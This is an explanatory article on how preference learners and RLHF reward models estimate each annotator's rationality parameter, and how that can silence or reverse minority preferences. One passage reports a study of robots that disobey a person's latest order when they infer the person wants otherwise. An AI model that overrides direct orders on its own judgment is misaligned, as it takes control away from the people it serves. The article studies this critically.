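# Fairness risks when preference learners estimate how rational each person is

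## What is a rationality parameter, and why estimate one for each person?

Preference learning methods are machine-learning methods that use people's choices to infer what they want. A preference learner shows people, called annotators, pairs of options, records which option they pick from each pair, and fits a scoring function that accounts for the picks. Companies use preference learning to train chatbots to give answers people like, and roboticists use it to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down.

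Annotators make mistakes, so a preference learner needs a rule that connects what a person wants with what the person picks. The usual rule has one adjustable number, the rationality parameter β (beta), which expresses how closely choices follow the scores that represent what the person wants. Many systems use the same β for everyone. Others estimate it for each person, or for each kind of person, and give less weight to the choices of people with low estimates. The statistical reason for this is that careful annotators supply more information than careless ones. But it may be unfair, because a group whose members receive low estimates has less influence on what the system learns.

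### How pairwise choices become a reward model

The best-known use of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model using scores learned from human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides RLHF into three stages. First, a language model learns to imitate example answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives preferred answers higher scores. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the first-stage model. Comparisons are useful because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

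The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The training record holds the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not how strong the preference was or the reason for it.

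Developers often build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. During training, a formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that the annotator picks the first. The training procedure then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes when the predicted probability of the annotator's choice was low. After many comparisons, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they use the same formula for choice.

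### The Boltzmann-rational model

That formula is the Boltzmann-rational model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A is better than B by one unit of reward. A person with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, a person with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a person with β = 0 picks it 50% of the time. As β grows without limit, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Under this model, people make mistakes mostly when the options are close in reward. If A is better by five units, even the person with β = 0.5 picks it 92% of the time.

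Some models assume that people keep making errors even when one option is far better than the other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because they held that people have some constant probability of error. Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the predicted share of correct choices levels off at 95% as the gap between the options grows. The fixed error rate represents occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong button, rather than the difficulty telling similar options apart that a low β represents.

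Both devices treat error as random noise. Random errors average out as answers accumulate, but a systematic bias pushes many people in the same direction, so more answers only make the wrong conclusion look firmer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classic psychology experiment. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No positive β can describe these answers, because whenever β is above 0, the formula gives the better option more than half of the choices.

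Horter and colleagues nevertheless use β to deal with bias. A language model estimates how likely it is that a pick reflects a cognitive bias. When the estimate is high, the method moves β for that comparison towards 0, so the comparison hardly counts. They tested the method on two sets of questions about reasoning errors, using simulated labels in which biased picks outnumbered sound ones, by default three to one. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. The experimenters could call a pick biased because the questions had an answer key or a measure of bias, but there is no such key when annotators compare the tone or politics of two answers.

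### Two readings of the same number

The formula is much older than RLHF, and its users have long disagreed about where the randomness comes from. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts two traditions. The psychologists L. L. Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959) treated individual choice as inherently random, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently on another occasion. The economist Daniel McFadden (1974) assumed that a person's tastes fully determine each choice, which looks random only because the analyst cannot see some of those tastes.

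In McFadden's model, an option's value to a person is the sum of a part shared by everyone with the same observed traits and a part specific to that person. If the individual parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the same form as in the Boltzmann-rational model, but β is replaced by a scale parameter that is inversely proportional to the spread of the individual parts. A low value of this parameter means that people with the same observed traits want very different things, which can occur even if nobody makes a mistake.

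McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that the work started from this thought about differing tastes and was tested by forecasting ridership on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened. The model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%, although McFadden added that the model's forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons. A preference learner that uses β to decide how far to trust each person has to distinguish whether the people who took the train had unusual tastes or had misjudged the alternatives, which a forecaster of passenger shares can leave open.

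Computer scientists adopted the formula in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal by watching them pursue it. The earliest methods, around 2000, assumed that the demonstrator made no mistakes. Later in that decade, several groups replaced this assumption with Boltzmann-rational choice, which allows for mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, then showed that the model applies to far more than demonstrations and comparisons. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over doing nothing, so the robot can infer that its planned movement was worse than stopping. They also derived the formula by modeling a person who settles for "good enough". In this derivation, β is lower when the person accepts results that are, on average, further from the best option.

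To learn from several pieces of behavior at once, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the pieces, giving each piece its own β. They assign these values to signals such as a correction or a comparison, but the mathematics is the same if each person has their own β.

### Why researchers stopped fixing β at 1

For years, most researchers either omitted β, which sets it to 1, or chose its value by rule of thumb, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out. This is reasonable when all the data come from one source and the rewards can take any scale, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. But when sources of unequal quality are used to learn the same reward, the ratio between their β values matters. Ghosal and colleagues were concerned with different types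 of feedback. Guiding a robot through a whole task is often harder than saying which of two routes is better, so demonstrations should contain more error than comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colors of the squares. In a calibration phase, a simulated person pursued four known rewards and gave five pieces of feedback on each, and the researchers chose the β that best explained this feedback. The system then received five new pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers compared the fitted β with the default of 1 and with the true value by measuring how much reward the system lost when it acted on what it had learned. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true value.

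Setting β too high did serious damage, while setting it too low did little. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is one unit worse. If the system uses β = 0.5, that pick still has a probability of 38% under the true reward, so the slip does little harm. If it uses β = 5, the probability is below 1%, and a single slip nearly rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. Lowering β equally for everyone does not harm fairness, but lowering it only for people about whom the system has little data would reduce their influence relative to others.

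Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, though less reliably. It improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted or who attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not from those who were too optimistic about outcomes. In many cases, learning with a fitted β was still much worse than learning with a full model of the bias.

A study with seven human participants had similar results. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using controls that the researchers had made slippery to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference to learning from comparisons, where participants were already close to perfect. The benefit was largest when the system could choose which type of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to establish how large the effect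 is in general. The experimenters had also told participants which reward to pursue, so any departure from it was by definition a mistake. RLHF annotators aren't told what to want, and Ghosal and colleagues left open the problem of estimating β without calibration.

### From types of feedback to individual people

The reasons for giving each type of feedback its own β apply equally to annotators, who differ in attention and expertise. Standard RLHF ignores these differences. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes it, each annotator may value a response differently, but training fits a single reward to the annotators' pooled choices. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting for how individual raters use a scoring scale, criticizes such a reward model for fitting an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

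In their survey, Liu and colleagues call annotator-specific rationality parameters "a common way" to model differences between annotators. The usual version assumes a shared reward, so annotators have the same underlying preferences and differ only in error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes work of this type on choosing which annotator to ask, where the annotators' models differ only in β. In a more recent variant, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) makes β a function of annotator characteristics, with β = 1 for everyone as a special case. Although annotator-specific parameters are "common" in research, developers still typically fix one β for all annotators in practice, according to Horter and colleagues.

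Annotators disagree often enough that their disagreement needs explaining. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 73% between the annotators of InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model from OpenAI, even after screening that favored people who agreed with the researchers. Two very different groups would produce that rate. In one, everybody wants the same thing and picks the better answer 84% of the time. In the other, nobody makes mistakes, but on each question 84% prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other.

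A group could receive a low β for two reasons. Its members may choose less consistently, perhaps because they are hurried or find the questions unclear. The low β is then accurate, but it still reduces their effective weight, which is how far one of their choices moves the learned reward compared with someone else's. Alternatively, its members may choose consistently but want something different from the majority, and a preference learner built on a shared reward counts each difference as an error. Either way, the group loses influence over the reward model, and so over any AI model that developers train against it. Collecting more answers would help people whose choices are noisy, since their errors would average out, but it would only add to the apparent evidence that people with different preferences are unreliable.

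## How does an estimated rationality level change a person's influence?

In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person's rationality level, β, determines how strongly each of their choices shifts the learned reward towards the option they picked, and how much each choice reduces uncertainty about the reward. This holds when all annotators share the same reward and the system already has a β for each of them.

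### The effective weight of one choice

Suppose annotators compare two options, A and B, and let d be the reward gap r(A) − r(B) that the system has to learn. Differentiating the logarithm of a choice's probability with respect to d gives the strength with which that choice pulls the maximum-likelihood estimate of d:

pull = β × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the choice under the current estimate, so surprising choices pull hardest. Before the system has learned anything, d is 0 and p is one half for everyone, so the pull is β/2. A person with β = 1.5 then pulls three times as hard as a person with β = 0.5. If these choices are the only evidence about A and B, the option whose supporters have the larger total β ends up with the higher reward, as if each person had cast β votes.

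The reduction in uncertainty depends on β more steeply. Statisticians measure it by the Fisher information, which for one choice is

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

Near indifference, where p is close to one half, this is β²/4, which is 0.5625 for a person with a β of 1.5 and 0.0625 for a person with a β of 0.5, a ratio of nine. β is squared because a person with a third of the β changes their choices only a third as much when the gap changes, and detecting a signal a third of the size takes nine times as many people.

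Both effects appear in an algorithm by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, which estimates rewards and workers' β values together. For a single pair of options, its reward update reduces to

d = ½ × (total β for A − total β for B) / (sum of κβ² over everyone)

The algorithm recomputes κ in each round. It equals ¼ when the options seem equally good and shrinks as the estimated gap grows.

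### Forty people against a hundred

Suppose a system has fitted each person's β on earlier questions and holds it fixed. On a new question, 40 people with β = 1.5 choose A and 100 people with β = 0.5 choose B. The total β is 60 for A and 50 for B, so the numerator is half the difference, or 5. The denominator is (40 × 2.25 + 100 × 0.25)/4, or 28.75. The first update puts d at 0.174, and after further updates it settles at about 0.175. The fit ranks A higher, although 71% of the people chose B.

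If β were 1 for everyone, the same choices would put B ahead by 0.92. With the fitted values, B would need more than 120 supporters to overtake A.

The lead of 0.175 is slightly smaller than its standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.19. But if ten times as many people split the same way, the lead would stay at 0.175 while the standard error would fall to 0.06. The system would then assign high confidence to the option that most people rejected.

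Some systems make a person's pull grow faster than β. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) judged that a pull proportional to β suppresses noisy annotators too weakly, so they added another factor that makes the pull roughly proportional to β squared. Under that rule, the 40 people in the example would outweigh up to 360 people with β = 0.5.

### The case for unequal weights

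Unequal weights are well justified when annotators share a reward and the β values are right. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood then gives the most accurate estimate that the choices allow. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2 for all 140 people, and each person chooses with the noise their β implies. A vote weighted by β ranks A first about 86% of the time, compared with about 82% for an unweighted vote. When people are nearly indifferent between the options, an unweighted vote loses about a quarter of the information in their choices.

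People with low β benefit from this too. They want the same thing as everyone else, so a more accurate reward model gives them more of what they want, even though their choices contributed less to it.

Shejole and colleagues tested weighting on a task where assuming a shared reward is realistic. In their largest dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two people in photographs was older, and the people's real ages gave the correct answers. Estimating each worker's β raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, but the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. The advantage became large when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately answered wrongly. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, the accuracy of unweighted methods fell sharply, while the accuracy of methods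 that estimated each worker's β fell much less. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, weighting raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%. In simulations, the weighted methods did somewhat worse when data were sparse, because a β estimated from a few answers is unreliable.

These results support weighting where a question has a correct answer. When preferences differ, people don't share one reward, so there is no single reward gap to estimate, and the fit returns an average of people's different gaps. If people are nearly indifferent and every β is correct, this average weights each person's gap by β squared. Suppose 40 people with β = 1.5 prefer A by 0.3, and 100 people with β = 0.5 prefer B by 0.3. An equal average puts B ahead by 0.13, but the weighted fit puts A ahead by about 0.17.

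In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues say that the central difficulty for statisticians is deciding what to estimate when annotators differ. The candidates they list are an average, a separate result for each subgroup, a personalized reward and a robust aggregate. A β-weighted fit estimates one particular average by default, and few people would pick that average if asked whose wishes should count.

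If everyone shared the same reward, a vote of 40 against 100 would be nearly impossible. At the fitted gap, a person with β = 0.5 has a 48% chance of choosing B, so the chance that all 100 do so is about 1 in 10³². Maximum likelihood still returns an answer because it finds the best value of d within the model without testing whether the model is plausible.

### Being asked fewer questions

People can also lose influence before they answer anything. Some active learning systems choose whom to ask as well as which question to ask next. When two options are close, a system that maximizes the information from each answer will select an annotator with β = 1.5 over one with β = 0.5. The annotator with the lower β then supplies fewer choices, and each choice has less effect on what the system learns.

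*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) simulates a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant to the student. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random (β = 0.01) and one is almost always right (β = 50). A system that could choose its professor learned the student's interests much more accurately than one whose professor was picked at random.

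However, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why the annotator with the highest estimated rationality level (β) is not always the best one to ask. A perfectly rational person picks A whether it is slightly better or far better than B, so their answers show only the order of the options. A less rational person mistakenly picks B more often when A is slightly better than when it is far better, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how large the gap is.

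The information formula shows when this matters. The values below are for one choice at different true gaps.

| Reward gap | Information at β = 1.5 | Information at β = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.059 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.049 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.2 |

The two people are equally informative at a gap of about 2.6. At larger gaps, the person with β = 1.5 is so predictable that their answer adds almost nothing. For any given gap, the most informative person picks the better option about 92% of the time.

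Barnett and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 teachers (their word for annotators) with β values from 0 to 4. For each question, the system asked the teacher whose answer should reduce its error the most. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher or picking teachers at random. The system began with high-β teachers, whose answers quickly establish which option is better, and moved to lower-β teachers as it began to refine its estimates of how much better.

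The advantage of noisy annotators can be tiny in practice. Freedman and colleagues note that their nearly random professor is sometimes more informative than the accurate one, because the best recommendation can depend on how much more relevant one type of paper is. But at a rationality level of β = 0.01, the nearly random professor picks the better type 50.75% of the time when the relevance gap is three units and 50.25% when it is one. Telling those rates apart takes thousands of answers, but each simulation lasted only 1,000 days.

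In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) proved that the most rational teacher is not always the most informative, and built a method that chooses the question and the teacher together. At each step, the method picks the pairing that would add the most to the total information about the reward, records the answer and refits the reward. In a simulation with 1,000 answers, choosing only the teachers cut the estimation error by about a third compared with random selection, and choosing both cut it by more than 60%.

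They also tried the method on the PRISM feedback dataset. They sorted annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each combination, so an entire group could receive more or fewer questions on a topic. They used the resulting reward models to pick answers that PRISM users had already rated. When the system chose questions in batches of 50, the picked answers had an average rating of 69.7 with joint selection and 68.7 with random selection. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3, and choosing only the teachers did slightly worse than random selection. The gains on real data were therefore small, and an average over all users doesn't show whether the groups with low β benefited.

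A low β therefore does not always reduce a person's influence. Late in training, or on questions with large gaps, an active learner may ask low-β annotators more often than others. What they gain from the extra questions depends on whether they agree with the current ranking. Suppose the system has A ahead by 4. A person with β = 0.5 who picks A pulls the estimate with a strength of 0.06, against 0.004 for a person with β = 1.5. If they pick B instead, the strengths are 0.44 and 1.50, so the person with the lower β would have to answer more than three questions for every one the other answers to have the same effect. A choice against the current ranking always pulls less when it comes from someone with a lower β.

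All three methods also assume a shared reward. Barnett and colleagues leave the case of teachers with different reward functions to future work, and give restaurants as an example of where tastes may differ. Freedman and colleagues set aside differences in values as an open problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions.

### Removal, override and reversal

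Developers may also drop an annotator altogether when their reliability score, any estimate of how trustworthy a person's labels are, falls below a threshold. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists, among the decisions that RLHF designers face, whether to remove an annotator who gives too many "unexpected responses". Unusual preferences produce such responses just as carelessness does. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between removing all the labels on a doubtful item and removing all those from a doubtful annotator. Removing an annotator discards even the answers they gave with care, and a small difference in score around the threshold decides whether a person has some influence or none.

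Other systems keep the annotator but override individual choices. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each comparison has a true preference, which the recorded label may get wrong. It estimates the probability that each label is correct from the annotator's reliability and the model's current prediction. Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 10% chance of being the better one. If the annotator's reliability is 95%, the label has a 68% probability of being correct, and training still favours the chosen answer. If the reliability is 60%, the probability falls to 14%, and training favours the answer that the annotator rejected.

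The method then sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct. Overriding an annotator's choice therefore lowers their reliability, which makes their next choice easier to override. Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the quality of answers. These gains show that the method can improve answers by one judge's standard, but not whether the choices it overrode were mistakes or minority preferences.

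A preference learner can also override a direct order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and then does what it estimates the person wants, even if that contradicts the latest order. They proved that, with a correct model of the person, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. In the long run, its advantage is larger when the person is less rational. But if the model omits something the person cares about, the robot mistakes orders that make sense only in light of that omission for errors. It then disobeys too often and can do worse than an obedient robot.

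A person loses influence most drastically when their β is negative, because the learner then reverses their choices. In their paper on reward uncertainty, Liu and colleagues interpret a value of zero or below as indicating non-expert or even adversarial behavior. If the 100 people in the earlier example had β = −0.5, their choices of B would count as evidence for A. Hosseini and colleagues designed their method to reverse choices this way so that it can learn from annotators who are consistently wrong.

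The method reverses the answers of whichever group of annotators is smaller. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who favored the worse option, it recovered the true reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three who favored the worse option, it learned the reverse of the true reward every time and gave the reliable annotator a negative weight. Hosseini and colleagues call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". The simulated annotators who favored the worse option were designed to be wrong, but a minority with opposite tastes would give the same answers and receive the same negative weight.

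## Can a system tell noisy choices from different preferences?

Choices alone do not show whether a person is careless or wants something unusual. A preference learner can estimate how consistent one person is compared with another only if it assumes that both want the same things. That assumption fails when a minority disagrees with a majority, which is the case that matters for fairness. Other information, such as response times or answers to questions with known answers, can help separate error from disagreement, but interpreting it also requires assumptions.

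### Choices reveal only β multiplied by reward

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on β multiplied by the reward gap. Suppose a careful person (β = 2) finds A slightly better than B, by 0.5, while a careless person (β = 0.5) finds A much better, by 2. Both products equal 1, so both people pick A 73% of the time. Repeating the question would measure the 73% more precisely but would not show which person is careless. Other questions don't help either if every gap is four times as large for the careless person.

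β is not identifiable from one person's choices, however many are observed, so many systems set it to 1. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is just another way of stating that only the product of β and preference strength can be estimated. Setting β to 1 does no harm when a system serves one person, but a system that combines several people's preferences has to decide whether a choice rate of 73% reflects a mild preference or a strong one.

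### Comparing people who want the same things

With choices from several people, a system can estimate how rational they are relative to each other, provided the reward gap between the options is the same for all of them. If one person picks A 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, the logarithms of their odds (88 to 12 and 62 to 38) are about 2 and 0.5. In the Boltzmann-rational model, these log-odds equal β times the reward gap. Dividing 2 by 0.5 cancels the shared gap, so the first person's β is about four times the second's.

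*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that uses this fact to estimate rewards and rationality together, without extra calibration data. The algorithm recovers the ratios between people's β values but not the values themselves, since the rewards can take any scale. In tests where trainers advised an agent on which actions to take, it worked better than assuming all trainers were equally rational.

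Yamagata and colleagues say in their abstract that the ratios are identifiable "given shared utilities". Without that condition, the ratio of four could just as well mean that both people are equally careful and one cares four times as much. Choices can sometimes show that two people do not share utilities. If they did, the ratio of their log-odds would be the same on every question, so a ratio of 4 on some questions and −4 on others rules out shared utilities. But a constant ratio does not prove that utilities are shared, and checking for one requires many answers to each question, while annotators usually answer a question once.

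### A careful person who looks careless

Suppose all reward gaps equal 1, and everyone follows their own preference 95% of the time. Everyone's true β is then the natural logarithm of 95/5, or 2.94. Suppose also that a system has learned the majority's reward and holds it fixed while it estimates β for a member of a minority, who disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the questions. This person picks the majority's favorite 95% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest, or 72.5% of the time overall.

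Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when choices violate the model's assumptions, the fit settles on the version of the model whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones. Here only β can vary and all the gaps are equal, so the closest version predicts 72.5% agreement with the majority. The fitted β is the natural logarithm of 72.5/27.5, or 0.97.

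| Questions on which the person disagrees with the majority | Choices that match the majority's preference | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 25% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 |
| 100% | 5% | −2.94 |

With a β of 0.97, each of the person's choices initially shifts the learned reward a third as much as a majority member's choice does, and the system treats it as carrying about a ninth as much information. Someone who shares the majority's preferences but makes mistakes 27.5% of the time would receive the same β.

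The two people's answers do follow different patterns, though. The careless person departs from the majority evenly across all questions, while nearly all of the minority member's departures are on the disputed quarter. A single β reflects only how often each person departs from the majority. The system fails to tell the two people apart because it assumes they share a reward.

The distortion is smaller when the minority helps shape the reward. Suppose 30% of annotators belong to a minority that disagrees on a quarter of the questions, and the system jointly fits the reward and one β for each group. The minority's β is then about 53% of the majority's, compared with 33% when the reward is fixed. The minority's choices narrow the learned reward gaps on the disputed questions, so those choices count as less serious errors.

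At 60% disagreement, β becomes negative, so the system treats the person's choices as evidence for the options they rejected. This helps predict the majority's preferences, because on a new question the opposite of this person's choice matches the majority's preference 59% of the time. But the more questions the person answers honestly, the further the reward moves from what they want. Limiting β to zero or above would stop the reversal, but the system would then ignore the person completely.

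Disagreement on more than half of all questions is probably rare when most questions are about accuracy or clear writing, because people largely agree on those. It is more likely in a dataset built from contested questions.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

In the Boltzmann-rational model, flipping the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Someone who reliably picks what they like therefore makes the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences who reliably picks what they dislike. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem extends far beyond the Boltzmann-rational model.

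"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the person's wants into behavior and includes every bias and limitation. It assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Even then, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly the observed behavior. The person could be perfectly rational and want whatever they did, want the opposite and get every decision wrong, or want nothing and act that way anyway.

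When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The three explanations above are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behavior. A sensible account of a person is probably much longer, since it has to specify each bias and its strength. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if someone finds a program for the sensible account, adding a few minus signs turns it into a program of about the same length for an account in which the person wants the opposite.

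One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. A language designed to favor the sensible account would have the answer built in. Their claim that sensible accounts are long is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but the problem of the reverse account does not depend on it.

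Another objection is that people infer one another's wants every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs, but a designer can build them into a system. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the reverse account. Another kind is prior knowledge about a person's attitude to risk, which Chen and Liu (2026) use in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* to help estimate the person's utility function and the size of the person's errors together.

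The theorem therefore leaves preference learning possible, but it shows that any estimate of β depends partly on assumptions the designers chose. Requiring β to be positive assumes only that people tend to pick what they like. A shared reward is a much stronger assumption, because it treats every disagreement with the learned reward as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that intuitions about rationality differ between cultures, so the designers' intuitions may not fit all annotators.

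### The same dispute in economics

Economists call β the scale parameter, and they have argued for decades about whether people differ in scale or in taste. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) explain that a person has a low scale when factors missing from the model strongly affect their choices. If a model of route choice includes only time and cost, a driver who always takes the prettier road will seem to choose partly at random. So a low β may mean the model leaves out something the person cares about.

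Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, proposed a way to test whether two groups have the same tastes and differ only in scale. If they do, every coefficient for one group (the weight it gives to time, cost and so on) is the same multiple of the corresponding coefficient for the other. Researchers can estimate this multiple and check whether it accounts for all the differences. Davis, Burton and Kragt likewise treat identical underlying preferences as the condition for comparing error between groups.

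*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) gives each person both a separate scale and separate tastes. Some economists concluded from work of this kind that most apparent differences in taste were really differences in scale. Hess and Rose objected that such models cannot separate the two, and illustrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between routes that differed in time and cost.

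A model that gave everyone the same tastes and the same scale implied that people would pay 37.91 kroner to save an hour. Hess and Rose then let scale vary between people but kept tastes the same, as a preference learner does when it combines a shared reward with a β for each person. This second model fitted the choices far better, but it implied that people would pay only 8.65 kroner. Letting tastes vary as well improved the fit by another large margin, so people did weigh time against cost differently. The second model's better fit therefore did not show that people had the same tastes, and assuming that they did had greatly changed the estimate of what they wanted.

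The next test added a separate scale for each person to models in which tastes already varied. When tastes followed a bell curve, this improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by about 307 units, which many researchers would have taken as strong evidence of differences in scale. But a bell curve implies that some people like paying more. When tastes followed a lognormal distribution, which excludes such people, the improvement was only about 3 units, so most of the apparent evidence for differences in scale came from the poor choice of curve.

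Hess and Train extended the criticism to models that link scale to demographic characteristics. They warn that when such a model also includes random variation in scale, the estimated effect of a characteristic on scale includes any differences in taste associated with that characteristic. Reward models that make β depend on annotator characteristics, such as the one by Liu, Lu and Sun, carry the same risk. For example, if older annotators prefer different answers, a model that uses the same reward function for everyone may estimate that their choices are noisier.

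Neither paper denies that people differ in how consistently they choose. Hess and Rose encourage researchers to explain differences in scale with measured characteristics or additional data, such as separate measures of how engaged respondents were, but warn that such models may still pick up something else. Hess and Train cite a comparison of models on ten datasets. On some, the best-fitting model let tastes vary but treated scale as the only reason people who are more sensitive to one feature, such as time, tend to be more sensitive to another, such as cost. But Hess and Train note that a dataset may be too small to reveal other links between tastes.

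### Options that a person cannot rank

Careful people may also choose inconsistently because they cannot rank the options. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a frightened patient, one more accurate and the other kinder. The annotator may have no firm view of how much kindness makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Philosophers and economists call such options incomparable. Unlike with equally good options, a small improvement to one would not settle the choice.

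*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a fully rational person who judges options by two standards. When forced to choose, the person gives each standard a weight, and the weights vary slightly from one decision to the next. If one answer is better by both standards, the person always picks it. If the standards conflict, small changes in the weights can reverse the choice, so an observer who assumes a single reward will conclude that the person makes errors.

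For example, suppose the person gives accuracy a weight of one half on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If answer A is better by 0.5 on both accuracy and kindness, the person picks it every time. If A is better by 3 on accuracy but worse by 2 on kindness, its average advantage is still 0.5, but the person picks it only about 81% of the time. A person's fitted β therefore depends partly on how often their questions involve such conflicts. A group could receive a low β because its members are torn over questions that other people find easy.

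Experiments suggest that forced choices make people look less consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, offered people real goods and either made them choose or let them defer the choice for a small cost. The supplement reports that 72% of the 215 people who could defer never contradicted themselves by choosing one good over another and later doing the reverse, compared with 56% of the 130 who could not defer. People who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves, which may explain part of the difference. Gerasimou (2021) found that models in which people cannot rank some options best explained the behavior of 22% of experimental subjects.

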